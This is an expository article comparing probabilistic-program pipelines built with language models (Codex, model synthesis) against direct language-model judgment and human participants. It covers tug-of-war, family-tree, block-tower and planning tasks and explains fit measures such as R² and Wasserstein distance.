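# Probabilistic Programs and Direct Language-Model Judgment on Everyday Reasoning: What the Comparisons Show

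## How a story becomes a probabilistic program, and what it is compared with

A probabilistic program is computer code that makes random choices. Each run produces one possible situation, such as one in which one athlete is strong, another slacks off, and the red team wins. The code defines a probability distribution over these situations, which determines how often each comes up over many runs. Cognitive scientists have long used such programs to model how people reason when they are unsure of the facts. Mainly since 2023, researchers have combined them with large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. The language model reads a short story and writes all or part of a program that describes it. A separate algorithm then uses the program to calculate the probability of each answer to a question about the story.

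An obvious alternative is to show the language model the story and ask it the question. Language models answer such questions fluently, so the extra step of writing a program needs a justification. Researchers have therefore compared the two methods on small everyday problems about falling blocks, other people's goals and beliefs, and the strength and effort of athletes, usually judging both against human participants' answers. The interest is partly psychological, because an old hypothesis in cognitive science holds that people reason by building a small mental model of the situation and working out what follows from it, and a system that does so explicitly offers a way to test this. The comparison also matters in practice, since a language model's answers to related questions may be inconsistent, whereas answers computed from a single program obey the rules of probability by construction.

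### Random choices, conditions and queries

The simplest random choice is a coin flip. In Church, a programming language that cognitive scientists use for this kind of modeling, the expression `(flip 0.5)` returns true half the time and false the other half. Programmers can combine random choices as they combine any other code, so an expression that requires two such flips to both come up true is true a quarter of the time. The steps determine the overall distribution, so programmers don't have to write it out. A dozen lines can define a distribution over far more situations than anyone could list.

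In a story about people, a trait can be uncertain but should not change each time the program refers to it. *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, 2014) uses eye color as an example. If a program flips a coin for Bob's eye color whenever the question comes up, Bob may have blue eyes on one line and brown eyes on the next. Church therefore has an operator, `mem`, that stores the result of the first flip, so Bob's eye color is random but stays fixed for the rest of the run. The programmer decides what each stored value applies to. A program can store one strength for each person and a separate effort for that person in each match, which expresses the everyday idea that strength lasts while effort varies.

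Definitions like these make up the program's world model, which specifies what variables exist, how they are distributed and how they affect one another. To reason about a particular story, the program also needs conditions, which keep only the situations where an observed fact holds, and queries, which name the expressions whose probable values someone wants to know. The posterior is the distribution over a query's possible answers after the conditions have been applied.

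The most literal way to compute a posterior is rejection sampling. The computer runs the world model many times, discards the runs in which the conditions do not hold, and records the value of the query in the rest. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, describe this as a "guess-and-check" approach, naive but always reliable. If 500 runs out of 1,000 meet the conditions, and the query is true in 350 of those 500, the posterior probability is about 0.70. Every further condition discards more runs, and a story full of unlikely events may leave hardly any. Other algorithms add up all the possibilities exactly, or explore the situations that fit the conditions step by step. They can be much faster, but they compute or approximate the same posterior.

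### A tug-of-war worked out by hand

The recurring story in this literature is a tug-of-war tournament, which Goodman and colleagues use to open their chapter. If one athlete beats another in a one-on-one match, and the loser goes on to beat three other people, it is reasonable to conclude that the winner of the first match is strong, even compared with the general population, although he has competed only once. That conclusion is weaker if the loser was not trying very hard in the first match. A match result is evidence about both strength and effort, so anyone reasoning from it has to judge how much each contributed.

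A cut-down version is small enough to calculate on paper. Each athlete is strong or weak with equal probability; a strong athlete pulls with a force of 2 and a weak one with a force of 1. In any given match an athlete is lazy with probability 1/4, and laziness halves the pull. The harder pull wins, and a coin settles ties. In simplified notation the program looks like this:

```
strong(person)      = flip(1/2)     # drawn once per person, then kept
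lazy(person, match) = flip(1/4)     # drawn once per person per match
pull(person, match) = (2 if strong(person), otherwise 1)
                      × (1/2 if lazy(person, match), otherwise 1)
beats(x, y, match)  = pull(x, match) > pull(y, match)
                      (if the pulls are equal: flip(1/2))

condition: beats(A, B, match 1)
condition: lazy(B, match 1)         # added when the news arrives
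query:     strong(A)
```

The four definitions at the top are the world model. Without any conditions, the probability that A is strong is 0.50.

Then A beats B. Nothing is known about B, so B pulls 2 with probability 3/8 (strong and trying), 1 with probability 1/2 (strong but lazy, or weak and trying) and 1/2 with probability 1/8 (weak and lazy). A strong A who tries pulls 2, which beats B with probability 5/8 and wins half of the ties, so A wins with probability 13/16. A strong A who is lazy pulls 1 and wins with probability 3/8. Since A is lazy one time in four, a strong A wins with probability 3/4 × 13/16 + 1/4 × 3/8 = 45/64. The same calculation for a weak A gives 3/4 × 3/8 + 1/4 × 1/16 = 19/64. A was equally likely to be strong or weak before the match, so the posterior probability that A is strong is 45/(45 + 19) = 45/64, or about 0.70.

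If we then learn that B was lazy, B can have pulled only 1 or 1/2, with equal probability. A strong A beats B with probability 15/16 and a weak A with probability 10/16, so the posterior probability that A is strong falls to 15/25, or 0.60. The win is still evidence that A is strong, but less than before, because even a weak athlete would probably have beaten B.

Statisticians call this pattern explaining away. Before the match, A's strength and B's laziness are independent, so learning that B will be lazy leaves the probability that A is strong at 0.50. Once A has won, either could explain the win, so evidence for one makes the other less likely. A's win alone raises the probability that B was lazy from 0.25 to 25/64, about 0.39. If a witness instead reports that B was pulling with full effort, the probability that A is strong rises to 10/13, about 0.77. The program needs no rule about excuses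 or flukes, because each result comes from applying a different condition or query to the same four definitions.

### What people do with such evidence

The experiments in the 2014 chapter come from Gerstenberg and Goodman's *Ping Pong in Church* (2012). Participants saw ping-pong tournaments, although later papers usually call the task the "Bayesian tug-of-war". The researchers wrote the world model by hand. It drew each player's strength from a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, made each player lazy in 10% of matches, halved a lazy player's strength and added teammates' strengths together.

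Thirty people recruited online each judged 20 tournaments of three matches, rating the strength of one player, A, on a slider from "very weak" to "very strong". In some tournaments, A beat the same opponent three times. In others, A beat three different opponents, or won only once, against a player B who then beat two others. Some tournaments had teams of two, with A's partner either fixed or changing. Across all the tournaments, the model's estimates of A's strength correlated with the participants' average ratings at 0.98. The median correlation with a single participant was 0.92, so the close fit was not just a result of averaging.

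In a second experiment, with 20 participants, a commentator who always told the truth revealed after each tournament that a certain player had been lazy in a certain match, and the participants rated A again. They explained away A's wins selectively. Learning that B had been lazy against A lowered A's rating considerably when A had beaten B once and B had gone on to beat two others, but one lazy match made little difference when A had beaten B three times. The ratings did not drop when the lazy player had no connection to A, which rules out a general drift toward the middle of the slider. The correlation between the ratings and the model's predictions was 0.97.

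Those figures are remarkably high for a program of a few lines, but the researchers helped the participants considerably by telling them that strength stays constant between games and that every player has a 10% chance of playing below their best. The fit is therefore good evidence that people draw roughly the right inferences from assumptions they are given, and weaker evidence that they would have made those assumptions unaided. The program also benefited from help, since experts wrote it for this one game.

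Writing the code can also introduce errors. In the February 2014 manuscript of the chapter by Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, the line that decides the winner has a less-than sign where it needs a greater-than sign, so the weaker team wins every match. The published chapter has the right sign, and the 2012 program also gives the win to the stronger team. With the wrong sign, the code would still run and return well-formed posteriors, but they would point in the wrong direction. An advantage of programs over bare answers is that every assumption is written out, so a reader can catch such a mistake, provided that someone reads the code.

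### Pipeline, direct judgment, people

A pipeline hands some of the programmer's work to a language model. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, proposed that understanding a sentence means translating it into code for a probabilistic world model, an idea they call rational meaning construction. A statement such as "Josh faced off against Lio and won" becomes a condition, and a question becomes a query. In their tug-of-war demonstration, the researchers still supplied the world model. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, used a model synthesis architecture (MSA), in which the language model also writes the world model. This difference affects how any result should be interpreted, because a good score partly reflects people's work when they wrote the world model.

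In direct judgment, the language model answers without a program. In the 2025 study, Wong and colleagues gave the model the same instructions and stories that their human participants saw and had it reply with numbers. In one version it answered immediately, and in the other it first wrote out its reasoning in ordinary language, a technique known as chain of thought. The chain-of-thought version is the more informative comparison. A pipeline produces a lot of text before it reaches an answer, and that text alone might account for some of its advantage over an immediate reply. Chain of thought also uses extra computation to produce text but runs no program, so a gap between it and the pipeline is better evidence that the program itself contributes something.

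Human answers are the standard for comparison. Most studies of this kind ask participants for one rating per question, as Gerstenberg and Goodman did. Wong and colleagues asked for five clicks on a scale from 0 to 100, so that a participant who thought an athlete was either very strong or rather weak could mark both possibilities instead of a middle value they did not believe. The language model also gave five numbers per question, with its earlier answers in context each time. The researchers chose a setting with more randomness because, with less, the model's answers hardly varied and matched the spread of human answers poorly. Where a hand-written model of the situation exists, studies often include it too, to show how much, if anything, a pipeline loses by doing without an expert.

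### Fitting people and being right

Human fit is how closely a system's judgments match those of people. A system can match people more closely and be less accurate, as a small case in the ping-pong experiments shows. The hand-written model rated player A slightly higher when A beat B once and B then beat two other players than when A beat B three times. The participants did not make this distinction. Their average ratings, on a slider from −50 to 50, were 26.2 and 27.8, a difference well within chance, and only 16 of the 30 leaned the way the model did. Gerstenberg and Goodman point out that a higher probability of laziness in the program would bring it into line with the average participant. But they had told the participants that the probability was 10%, so the adjusted program would fit people better but be a worse answer to the problem as stated.

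A system can also score well on human fit by sharing people's mistakes, while one that calculates correctly scores badly. In the worked example above, the correct probability that A is strong, after the news about B, is 0.60. If people gave the news too little weight and answered 0.68 on average, a system that output 0.68 would fit them perfectly but be wrong, and a system that computed 0.60 would be right but score lower on human fit.

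The worked example has a right answer because its rules are given, but most everyday stories come without rules. Nobody can look up how often canoeists slack off or how much a sore shoulder slows them down. Two sensible programs may differ on both and return different posteriors, each computed without error. Human judgment is often the only standard available for such stories, which is a good reason for researchers to use it, but comparing answers with it measures how closely they resemble people's answers, not whether they are correct.

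### How researchers measure the fit

The commonest measure starts from average answers. For each question the researchers take the mean of the human judgments and the mean of the system's judgments, and then compute the correlation, r, between the two lists. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Many papers report its square, R², which is the share of the variation in one list that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for; the ping-pong correlation of 0.98 corresponds to an R² of about 0.96. Consider invented mean answers to four questions:

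| Question | People | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| R² with people | | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Both systems miss by exactly 20 points on every question. System X always misses in the same direction, so it preserves the pattern of the human answers and gets a perfect R². System Y reverses the order of questions 1 and 2, and of questions 3 and 4. R² measures how closely a system matches people's views of which athlete is stronger, and by how much relative to the others, but it does not detect a constant error. Psychologists often want only this relative pattern, but the omission is serious for anyone who needs the probabilities themselves.

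Averages also hide disagreement. Suppose half of the answers to a question are 20 and half are 80. A system that always answers 50 matches their mean exactly, although no person gave that answer. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, measures this mismatch as the average distance that one set of answers must move along the scale to match the other. Here every answer of 50 must move 30 points, so the distance is 30. A system that answered 30 half of the time and 70 the other half would have a distance of 10, and one that reproduced the split exactly would have a distance of 0. Better performance means a higher R² but a lower Wasserstein distance.

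Before computing this distance in their 2025 study, Wong and colleagues sorted the answers into ten buckets along the scale, which removes differences too fine to matter. They also pooled everyone's clicks, so 20 people with five clicks each yield 100 answers to a question. A wide spread in the pool can mean that each person was unsure or that confident people disagreed, and the distance does not distinguish between the two.

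Neither number means much unless we know how well people agree with each other. To estimate this agreement, called the noise ceiling, researchers split the participants at random into two halves, treat one half as a model of the other, and compute the same measure. If one half gave mean answers of 20, 40, 60 and 80 to four questions and the other half gave 30, 30, 70 and 70, the R² between them would be 0.80. A system that reached 0.78 against people would then predict them about as well as they predict each other, while one that reached 0.36 would have much room to improve. Because a single split may be unrepresentative, Wong and colleagues repeated theirs 1,000 times and reported the range of results. For Wasserstein distance, the same procedure gives a floor, which is the distance between the two halves.

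The term "ceiling" is slightly misleading because a system can exceed it. The average of half a group is noisier than the average of the whole group, so a system compared with the whole group's average may score higher than the two halves do when compared with each other. When participants are few or disagree a lot, the ceiling drops and the range around it widens, so a system can more easily fall "within the human range" without closely resembling people.

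## Demonstrations that language models can translate everyday language into probabilistic code

In the ping-pong experiments, Gerstenberg and Goodman translated sentences such as "A beat B" into Church by hand. Rational meaning construction, which Wong and colleagues proposed in June 2023, uses a language model for this step. It defines meaning as a mapping from a sentence, in its context, to a distribution over expressions in a "probabilistic language of thought". The language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in 1975, is that people think in an internal symbolic code distinct from any spoken language. Wong and colleagues make this code probabilistic and use Church to represent it.

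This definition includes context because the same word can require different code. "Many" grains of sand is a much larger number than "many" mugs on a table. The mapping produces a distribution because a sentence often has several acceptable readings. When the researchers let the language model choose its output more freely, it sometimes translated "most" as more than half of the objects and sometimes as more than 80%.

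Older translation programs, known as semantic parsers, relied on hand-written rules or on training examples from one narrow subject, and they worked poorly on unexpected wording. Wong and colleagues instead used Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on source code. Programmers often explain their code in English comments, so its training data included many English descriptions next to the code they describe.

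### From a sentence to a line of code

Codex continues whatever text it receives. For the tug-of-war, that text (the prompt) opens with a complete world model of about 20 lines. Strength follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Each player also has a laziness somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, which is the probability of pulling at half strength in any match. A few sample translations follow, each with an English sentence as a comment and its code underneath. The last line is a new sentence with no code. Abridged, the end of the prompt looks like this:

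```
;; Query: If Mary played against Tom, who would win?
(query (won-against '(mary) '(tom)))

;; Condition: Sue is very strong.
(condition (> (strength 'sue) 75))

;; Condition: Even working as a team, Lio and Alex
;; still could not beat Josh!
```

Church puts the operator first, so `(> (strength 'sue) 75)` means that Sue's strength is greater than 75. Codex continues the pattern with a line that amounts to `(condition (not (won-against '(lio alex) '(josh))))`. It picked the right function from the world model even though the English sentence contains neither "won" nor "against". Codex turns each question into a query, and Church then collects 1,000 simulated worlds that satisfy every condition given so far in the story. A person still has to label each sentence as a condition or a query, although the researchers expect that a language model could do that too.

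Codex also assigned numbers to vague words, translating "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9, and "several of the faculty" as at least three of them. About 31% of players in this world model are stronger than 60, so 60 is a sensible threshold for "pretty strong". A threshold of 65, which 23% of players exceed, would also be sensible, but would give a somewhat different posterior. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are arbitrary.

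A translation can express only what the world model defines. Codex left out the hint in "even working as a team" that Lio and Alex coordinated well, because the program has no variable for coordination. It also could not have translated the commentator's news in the second ping-pong experiment, such as "B was lazy in the first match," because the 2023 program draws each player's effort afresh whenever it compares two teams and never stores the result. The program can represent that Josh is lazy in general, but representing that he was lazy on a particular occasion would require changing the world model.

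### Four domains

The tug-of-war example illustrates probabilistic reasoning. Josh beats Lio, then Alex, then both of them together, and the program estimates his expected strength at a little less than one standard deviation above average. That is a modest estimate for an unbeaten player, but the average player in this world model slacks off in half of all matches. The program gives Gabe, a newcomer, a 23.9% chance of beating Josh. The example also shows explaining away with English sentences as the input. If Gabe is then reported to have beaten Josh, the estimate of Gabe's strength is lower when Josh is described as having "a propensity to slack off" and higher when he is described as rarely lazy.

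For relational reasoning, the researchers wrote a program that generates random family trees of up to three generations. In one example, Avery has a sister named Blake, their father is Charlie, and Charlie is Dana's grandfather. Codex translates "Blake has two kids" into `(condition (= (length (children-of 'blake)) 2))`. The probability that Blake is Dana's parent then rises above 80%, since Blake certainly has children and Avery may have none. Adding that Dana is an only child reduces the probability to zero. The prompt did not define "only child", so Codex had to build that condition from relations the prompt did define. Both the judgment of likelihood and the strict deduction come from the same set of sampled family trees.

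The physical domain includes still scenes of mugs, cans and bowls, and moving scenes in which a red object may run into a blue one. A sample translation in the prompt for the moving scenes covers the sentence "a red ball is pushed hard to the right". In simplified notation it reads:

```
condition: some object x has color(x) = red,
           shape(x) = sphere and push(x) > 6
```

The strength of a push follows a bell curve centered on 5 with a standard deviation of 3, so about 37% of pushes count as hard. A small physics simulator inside the program then moves the objects step by step, and a user can query how fast the blue ball rolls away. Under the program's collision formula, a red ball of mass 5 sends a stationary blue ball off at 1.67 times the red ball's initial speed if the blue ball has a mass of 1, and at 0.67 times if it has a mass of 10. Adding the condition that the blue ball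 is heavy therefore lowers the estimated speed, although nobody wrote a rule that heavy balls roll away more slowly.

For social reasoning, the program contains a map of a campus with three restaurants, and a planner that works out each person's best route given their tastes, which restaurants are open and whether they own a bike. One sample translation turns "Bob walked North on Danner" into a condition that Bob's route includes that action. Bob starts at the office, and only the sushi place would take him north on Danner Street, so the program can infer that he wants sushi and that the sushi place is open. It can also infer that he has no bike, because cycling on a road takes less effort than walking. This is inverse planning, which means inferring people's goals and circumstances from what would make their actions sensible. The program simplifies this by assuming that Bob always knows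 which restaurants are open.

### New words and a new world model

The researchers wrote all of these world models, along with the simulator, the planner and the sample translations. The physical model has more than 400 lines of Church code for two objects moving in one dimension, while Codex contributed a few lines per sentence. Wong and colleagues saw the need to write world models by hand as a serious limitation, since children learn about families and restaurants without anyone programming that knowledge into them. They also tested whether Codex could add to a world model.

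A statement of general knowledge becomes a definition, which adds a new term to the program. The researchers marked these statements by ending the prompt with "Define:". In one such statement, *pāan'i*, a word from the language of the Northern Paiute people of the western United States, means the sister of one's father. Codex wrote a new relation by combining the existing ones for "sister" and "father", and later sentences could use it. The researchers had found the word in a century-old manuscript, and a web search for it returned nothing, so Codex probably had not memorized the answer. Codex did worse with "uncle" before anyone explained the word. Its first definition included any sibling of a parent, even sisters, and left out the husbands of aunts.

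In the most ambitious demonstration, Codex wrote the tug-of-war model from a description in English. The prompt began with a world model of an unrelated subject, diseases and their symptoms, followed by a description of the game, one sentence at a time. Codex translated "Each person has a percentage of the time that they are lazy" as `(define laziness (mem (lambda (person) (uniform 0 1))))`. Its program matched the hand-written one except for some names and numbers.

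This is a real step beyond translating match results, but Codex had a lot of help. The description stated that a team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths and that a lazy player contributes half, so Codex had little of the structure to work out. The hardest choice in the program is which random values to store and which to draw again, and a comment in the medical example explained this distinction by saying that a person's cough persists, but whether they cough on a given visit to the doctor varies. Church code for this kind of tournament had also been in print since 2012, so Codex may have seen it in training. The researchers concede that their examples needed an explicit link between the instructions and the code, whereas people usually understand a situation without being told its rules.

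### What kind of evidence this is

The examples show that a language model can turn ordinary English into working probabilistic code, but the paper gives no figure for how often it succeeds. Wong and colleagues call the examples "illustrative and pedagogical" and say they chose them for simplicity and clarity. They did not score Codex on a fixed set of sentences, report how many attempts a translation took, or compare the posteriors with human participants' answers.

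The success rate matters because errors add up over a story. If a translator gets 95% of sentences right and its errors are independent, it will get a whole ten-sentence story right only about 60% of the time. One wrong condition can distort the posterior. Even the researchers' own sample translations contain errors. In the appendix, which carries a warning that its code may be out of date, the code for "A blue ball is somewhat light" tests for a red cube, though the world model generates only spheres and blocks.

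The paper reports no measured comparison with direct judgment either. Its only first-hand report is a remark that in "preliminary evaluations" language models sometimes appeared to approximate the intended reasoning and sometimes, particularly on more complex variations, gave answers that diverged from the researchers' intuitions. The paper gives no model names, number of trials, or scores for these evaluations, and the researchers whose intuitions served as the standard had built the alternative. The paper also contrasts Church's full distribution over Josh's strength with a language model that "can only respond with textual statements". This understates what direct judgment can do, because anyone can ask a language model for a number, as the 2025 study of the model synthesis architecture did.

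### Should language models translate and programs reason?

Because little had been measured, the case for the approach in 2023 rested mainly on an argument about what each component does well. The patterns that link words to meanings recur across huge numbers of sentences, so a system can learn them once and reuse them. The situations people reason about recur much less. A system that learns patterns from text should therefore translate more reliably than it reasons about unfamiliar combinations of facts, while an inference algorithm applies the same procedure even when the facts are unusual.

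*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026), an essay in *Daedalus*, restates this argument and adds evidence about minds. Tenenbaum co-authored the 2023 paper and has spent 25 years building Bayesian models of cognition. He notes that infants and mice model the physical world and act on it without language, and that brain imaging suggests the human language system is distinct from the systems for other kinds of thinking. He concludes that thinking comes first and language extends it, and that the AI industry has the order "backward" when it treats language as the source of thinking and everything else as a tool. He prefers a system in which the language model only has to understand language, so a much smaller model might be enough.

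The facts about infants and brains support a claim about how people think, but they don't show that engineers must build machines the same way. For evidence about performance, Tenenbaum cites a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which language models that accept images did poorly at matching people's judgments about pictures of block towers. He contrasts this with an experiment in which a pipeline given written descriptions of blocks came close to human judgments. Because one test used pictures and the other used text, the comparison can't show how much the program contributed.

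Other researchers have divided the work similarly for games. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a language model translates the rules of a board or card game into Python code, and a planning algorithm uses the code to choose moves. The researchers say they did this because language models often make illegal or shallow moves when they choose directly. This argument applies better to games than to everyday stories, because a game's rules determine which moves are legal.

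A skeptic can answer that a language model able to write a correct probabilistic program may also be able to reason without one. To write the tug-of-war program from scratch, it has to represent strength as lasting and effort as varying. The rest is calculation, which it might do internally or in a chain of thought. The small tournament in the previous section took only a few lines of fractions. Wong and colleagues accept that language models may in principle recover the right representations and algorithms, and they suggest training a network on the answers that probabilistic programs produce, so that it can skip the program. They hypothesize that any system that reasons well about language must perform these computations "explicitly or implicitly". On that view, a language model that succeeded by direct judgment would have an implicit world model, so its success would not refute the theory,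 though it would weaken the practical case for writing the program out.

The skeptic's answer is weak for the four domains, where people supplied the world models and Codex needed to know almost nothing about tug-of-war. It gets stronger as the language model writes more of the program. Tenenbaum acknowledges that people wrote at least part of the code wherever such models predict human judgments closely, and to remedy this he proposes having the system write a small model for each new situation. Even then, knowing how to set up a calculation is different from getting it right, since someone can write a correct program for multiplying ten-digit numbers and still get the product wrong in their head.

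Wong and colleagues also argue for keeping the program even if language models come to reason well, because engineers could check the translation and the inference separately. Anyone who doubts the threshold for "pretty strong" can change it and rerun the program. A reader can also inspect a chain of thought, but its conclusion may not follow from its steps.

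## Experiments on physical scenes described in words

*Grounded physical language understanding with probabilistic programs and simulated worlds* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, measured for one domain what the rational meaning construction paper had only illustrated. It compared a pipeline, direct judgment and people on 64 short descriptions of a table with stacks of red and yellow blocks. Each time, the question was whether more red or more yellow blocks would land on the floor if someone bumped the table hard enough to knock off at least one. Answers ran from 1 (definitely more red) to 7 (definitely more yellow).

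The descriptions drew on four kinds of concept: numbers, positions, adjectives such as "tall", and quantifiers such as "most". Sixteen easy descriptions used one kind. One of these mentions four red stacks and one yellow stack. Another 24 combined two kinds, and the 24 hardest combined three or four. In one of the hardest, there are at least five stacks, most of them red and most on the right side of the table, and no more than half of them are tall. The researchers recruited 160 people online, and each rated 16 descriptions, which gave about 40 ratings per description.

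### Simulating falling blocks

The task comes from earlier experiments with pictures. In 2013, Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people judge a pile of blocks by running a rough simulation of it in their heads. Their model does this with a physics engine, the kind of software that calculates how objects move in video games. According to Tenenbaum, the model reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from an image and simulates the next few moments. A viewer can't tell exactly where each block is, so the model runs many slightly different versions of the scene. *Life and Understanding*, a more skeptical account, explains that the model uses these runs as statistical samples.

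According to Tenenbaum, the model matched people's judgments of whether towers were stable, and did almost as well on pictures of red and yellow blocks on a table, without training on either task. These results don't settle how people make such judgments. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, a study of monkeys' brains, describes a continuing debate over how much people simulate and how much they rely on simpler rules of thumb, which can often give similar answers.

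### From a description to a rating

Zhang and colleagues kept the simulation and replaced the picture with text. They wrote the world model by hand in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language based on JavaScript. Each run puts between one and eight stacks on the table and chooses a color, height and position for each at random. Codex, the code-trained language model from the previous section, then translates the description into conditions. Its prompt contained the world model and ten sample translations that the researchers had written. For a sentence about one tall yellow stack on the left edge of the table, Codex wrote a condition equivalent to this:

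```
condition: count(stacks that are yellow, tall,
                 on the left and on an edge) = 1
```

The program treats "tall" as a fixed threshold, and the uncertainty comes from the random heights. Suppose, for illustration, that stacks of five or more blocks count as tall, that no stack has more than eight, and that each height is 0.7 times as likely as the one below it. A tall stack then has five blocks 39% of the time, six 28%, seven 19% and eight 14%. Anything the description leaves out also stays random, including whether there are other stacks on the table. The program doesn't represent uncertainty about where "tall" begins, although people may well disagree about that.

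To produce one rating, the pipeline uses rejection sampling to find ten scenes that satisfy the conditions. It simulates each scene in Box2D, an existing game engine, where a fast, bullet-like object hits the table to provide the bump. The program then converts the results to the seven-point scale, so if more yellow blocks fall in eight of the ten scenes, the rating is 6. The researchers repeated this procedure 40 times per description, as if 40 people had each imagined ten scenes.

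They chose ten scenes per rating because Battaglia and colleagues had estimated that people run between 5 and 13 mental simulations when they answer questions about similar scenes. With so few scenes, chance alone spreads out the pipeline's 40 ratings, which would be almost identical if each used a thousand scenes. Some of the pipeline's success at matching the spread of human answers therefore depends on an assumption taken from the picture experiments.

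### Results for simple and complex descriptions

To test direct judgment, the researchers gave Codex the participants' instructions, a description and the question, and recorded the probability it assigned to each number from 1 to 7. In another version, the prompt also included ten other descriptions with human answers. In both versions, Codex answered without first writing out any reasoning. The table gives the R² between each system's average ratings and people's.

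| Descriptions | Pipeline | Direct judgment | Direct judgment with ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Easy (16) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Moderate (24) | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Challenging (24) | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

On the challenging descriptions, neither version of direct judgment had a statistically significant correlation with people's judgments. The pipeline also got worse, but much less so. Its performance was fairly even across concepts, with an R² between 0.67 for positions and 0.80 for adjectives. Direct judgment without examples reached 0.47 on descriptions with quantifiers or negation, but no more than 0.27 on the other three kinds.

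The pipeline also matched the distribution of human answers more closely. Its average Wasserstein distance was 0.62 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.69 for direct judgment and 1.20 for direct judgment with examples. Codex often favored the extremes, 1 and 7, when it had no examples. Given examples, it tended to spread its probability fairly evenly over the scale, which brought it closer to the general range of human answers but didn't help it tell one scene from another. The examples therefore reduced the distance but made the other measure slightly worse.

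Zhang and colleagues also looked at the ten descriptions on which the pipeline differed most from people, some of which had exact answers. If half of the blocks are yellow and half are red, for example, people choose 4, the middle of the scale, but the pipeline estimates the answer by sampling. Even if each color is equally likely to win every simulation, ten simulations split five to five only about a quarter of the time, and any other split moves the rating away from 4. Direct judgment with examples did better on these descriptions.

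Other differences came from what people inferred from a description beyond its literal meaning. When a description mentioned blocks at the edge of the table, people gave those blocks more weight than the pipeline did, apparently because they assumed that the speaker had mentioned the edge for a reason. The pipeline took every sentence literally. The researchers found only one clear mistranslation among these ten descriptions, in which "several" became "more than one", so Codex's translation errors explain little of the remaining gap between the pipeline and people, at least for these descriptions.

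### The program or the physics engine

Unlike direct judgment, the pipeline used a program to keep track of all the facts in the description at once and a physics engine, Box2D, to work out which blocks would fall. Codex didn't have to write any of the physics, and the researchers had also supplied the world model. A large gain over direct judgment could come mostly from the program, mostly from the engine, or from both.

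The results by difficulty give some evidence that the program contributes to the pipeline's advantage, but the same pattern would appear if most of the advantage came from the physics engine. The gap in R² between the pipeline and direct judgment without examples grew from 0.18 on the easy descriptions to 0.53 on the challenging ones, as the number of facts to combine increased. Every question involves the same kind of bump, so a language model that lacked only physics should have struggled with the easy descriptions too. But the easy descriptions may hardly need physics. If there are four red stacks and one yellow stack, the more common color is a reasonable guess. In the harder descriptions, height and position often favor different answers, so it matters how the blocks fall.

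Tuning the physics settings by hand raised the pipeline's R² by less than 0.04, which suggests that the fine details of the physics matter little, but every version still used a physics engine. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to keep the program but replace Box2D with a crude rule, such as letting only blocks near the edge fall. They could also give a language model the simulation results and ask it for a rating. The experiment included neither condition.

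Studies of other problems come closer to the second test. Ruibo Liu and colleagues connected a language model to a physics simulator in *Mind's Eye* (2022). The workshop version of the blocks paper describes the *Mind's Eye* questions as deterministic and textbook-style, so they didn't test judgments about vaguely described scenes. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) reports that language models were better at summarizing and reasoning about physical events when given annotations based on patterns found in simulation records. This suggests that simulation output in a suitable form can help a language model without a probabilistic program to process it. The result doesn't show how much of the pipeline's advantage on the red and yellow blocks came from Box2D.

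### Judging towers from photographs

Tenenbaum contrasts the blocks pipeline with *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025). In that study, five vision-language models and 107 people were shown 100 photographs of towers of two to four wooden blocks and asked whether each tower was stable. People were right 65.6% of the time, so the task was hard for them too. Only OpenAI's GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored above chance, both slightly, and only GPT-4V's result was statistically significant. GPT-4V was also the only model whose answers were related to people's, with an R² of 0.066, compared with 0.354 between individual participants and the human average.

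Tenenbaum emphasizes that the models failed at this despite handling basic visual tasks such as recognizing the blocks' colors. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues are more cautious and think that poor basic vision may partly explain the weak results. All the models could name the background color almost perfectly, but most did worse at listing the blocks' colors from top to bottom. Judging stability also requires finer vision than naming colors does. *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks* (2016) explains that in a single stack, a block falls if the combined center of mass of that block and everything above it is not over the block below. Near that limit, a small error in judging a block's position reverses the answer.

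A written description removes this problem because it states that a stack is tall or near the edge. The two studies also asked different questions and measured fit differently. An R² of 0.76 for averages over about 40 people isn't comparable with 0.066 for individual yes-or-no answers, which are much noisier. The photograph study ran neither a pipeline nor the 2013 simulation model on its towers.

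Newer models have improved unevenly. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (2025), Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues tested two small versions of Qwen2-VL, an open model. Before further training, both scored at about chance on computer-generated towers. After training on 10,000 images of towers with two to four blocks, they judged 68% to 83% of similar towers correctly, roughly matching or beating people. But on photographs of real towers, the larger version beat chance only when the tower had four blocks. Its agreement with people on the photographs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.31 after training on people's answers and 0.10 after training on the correct answers.

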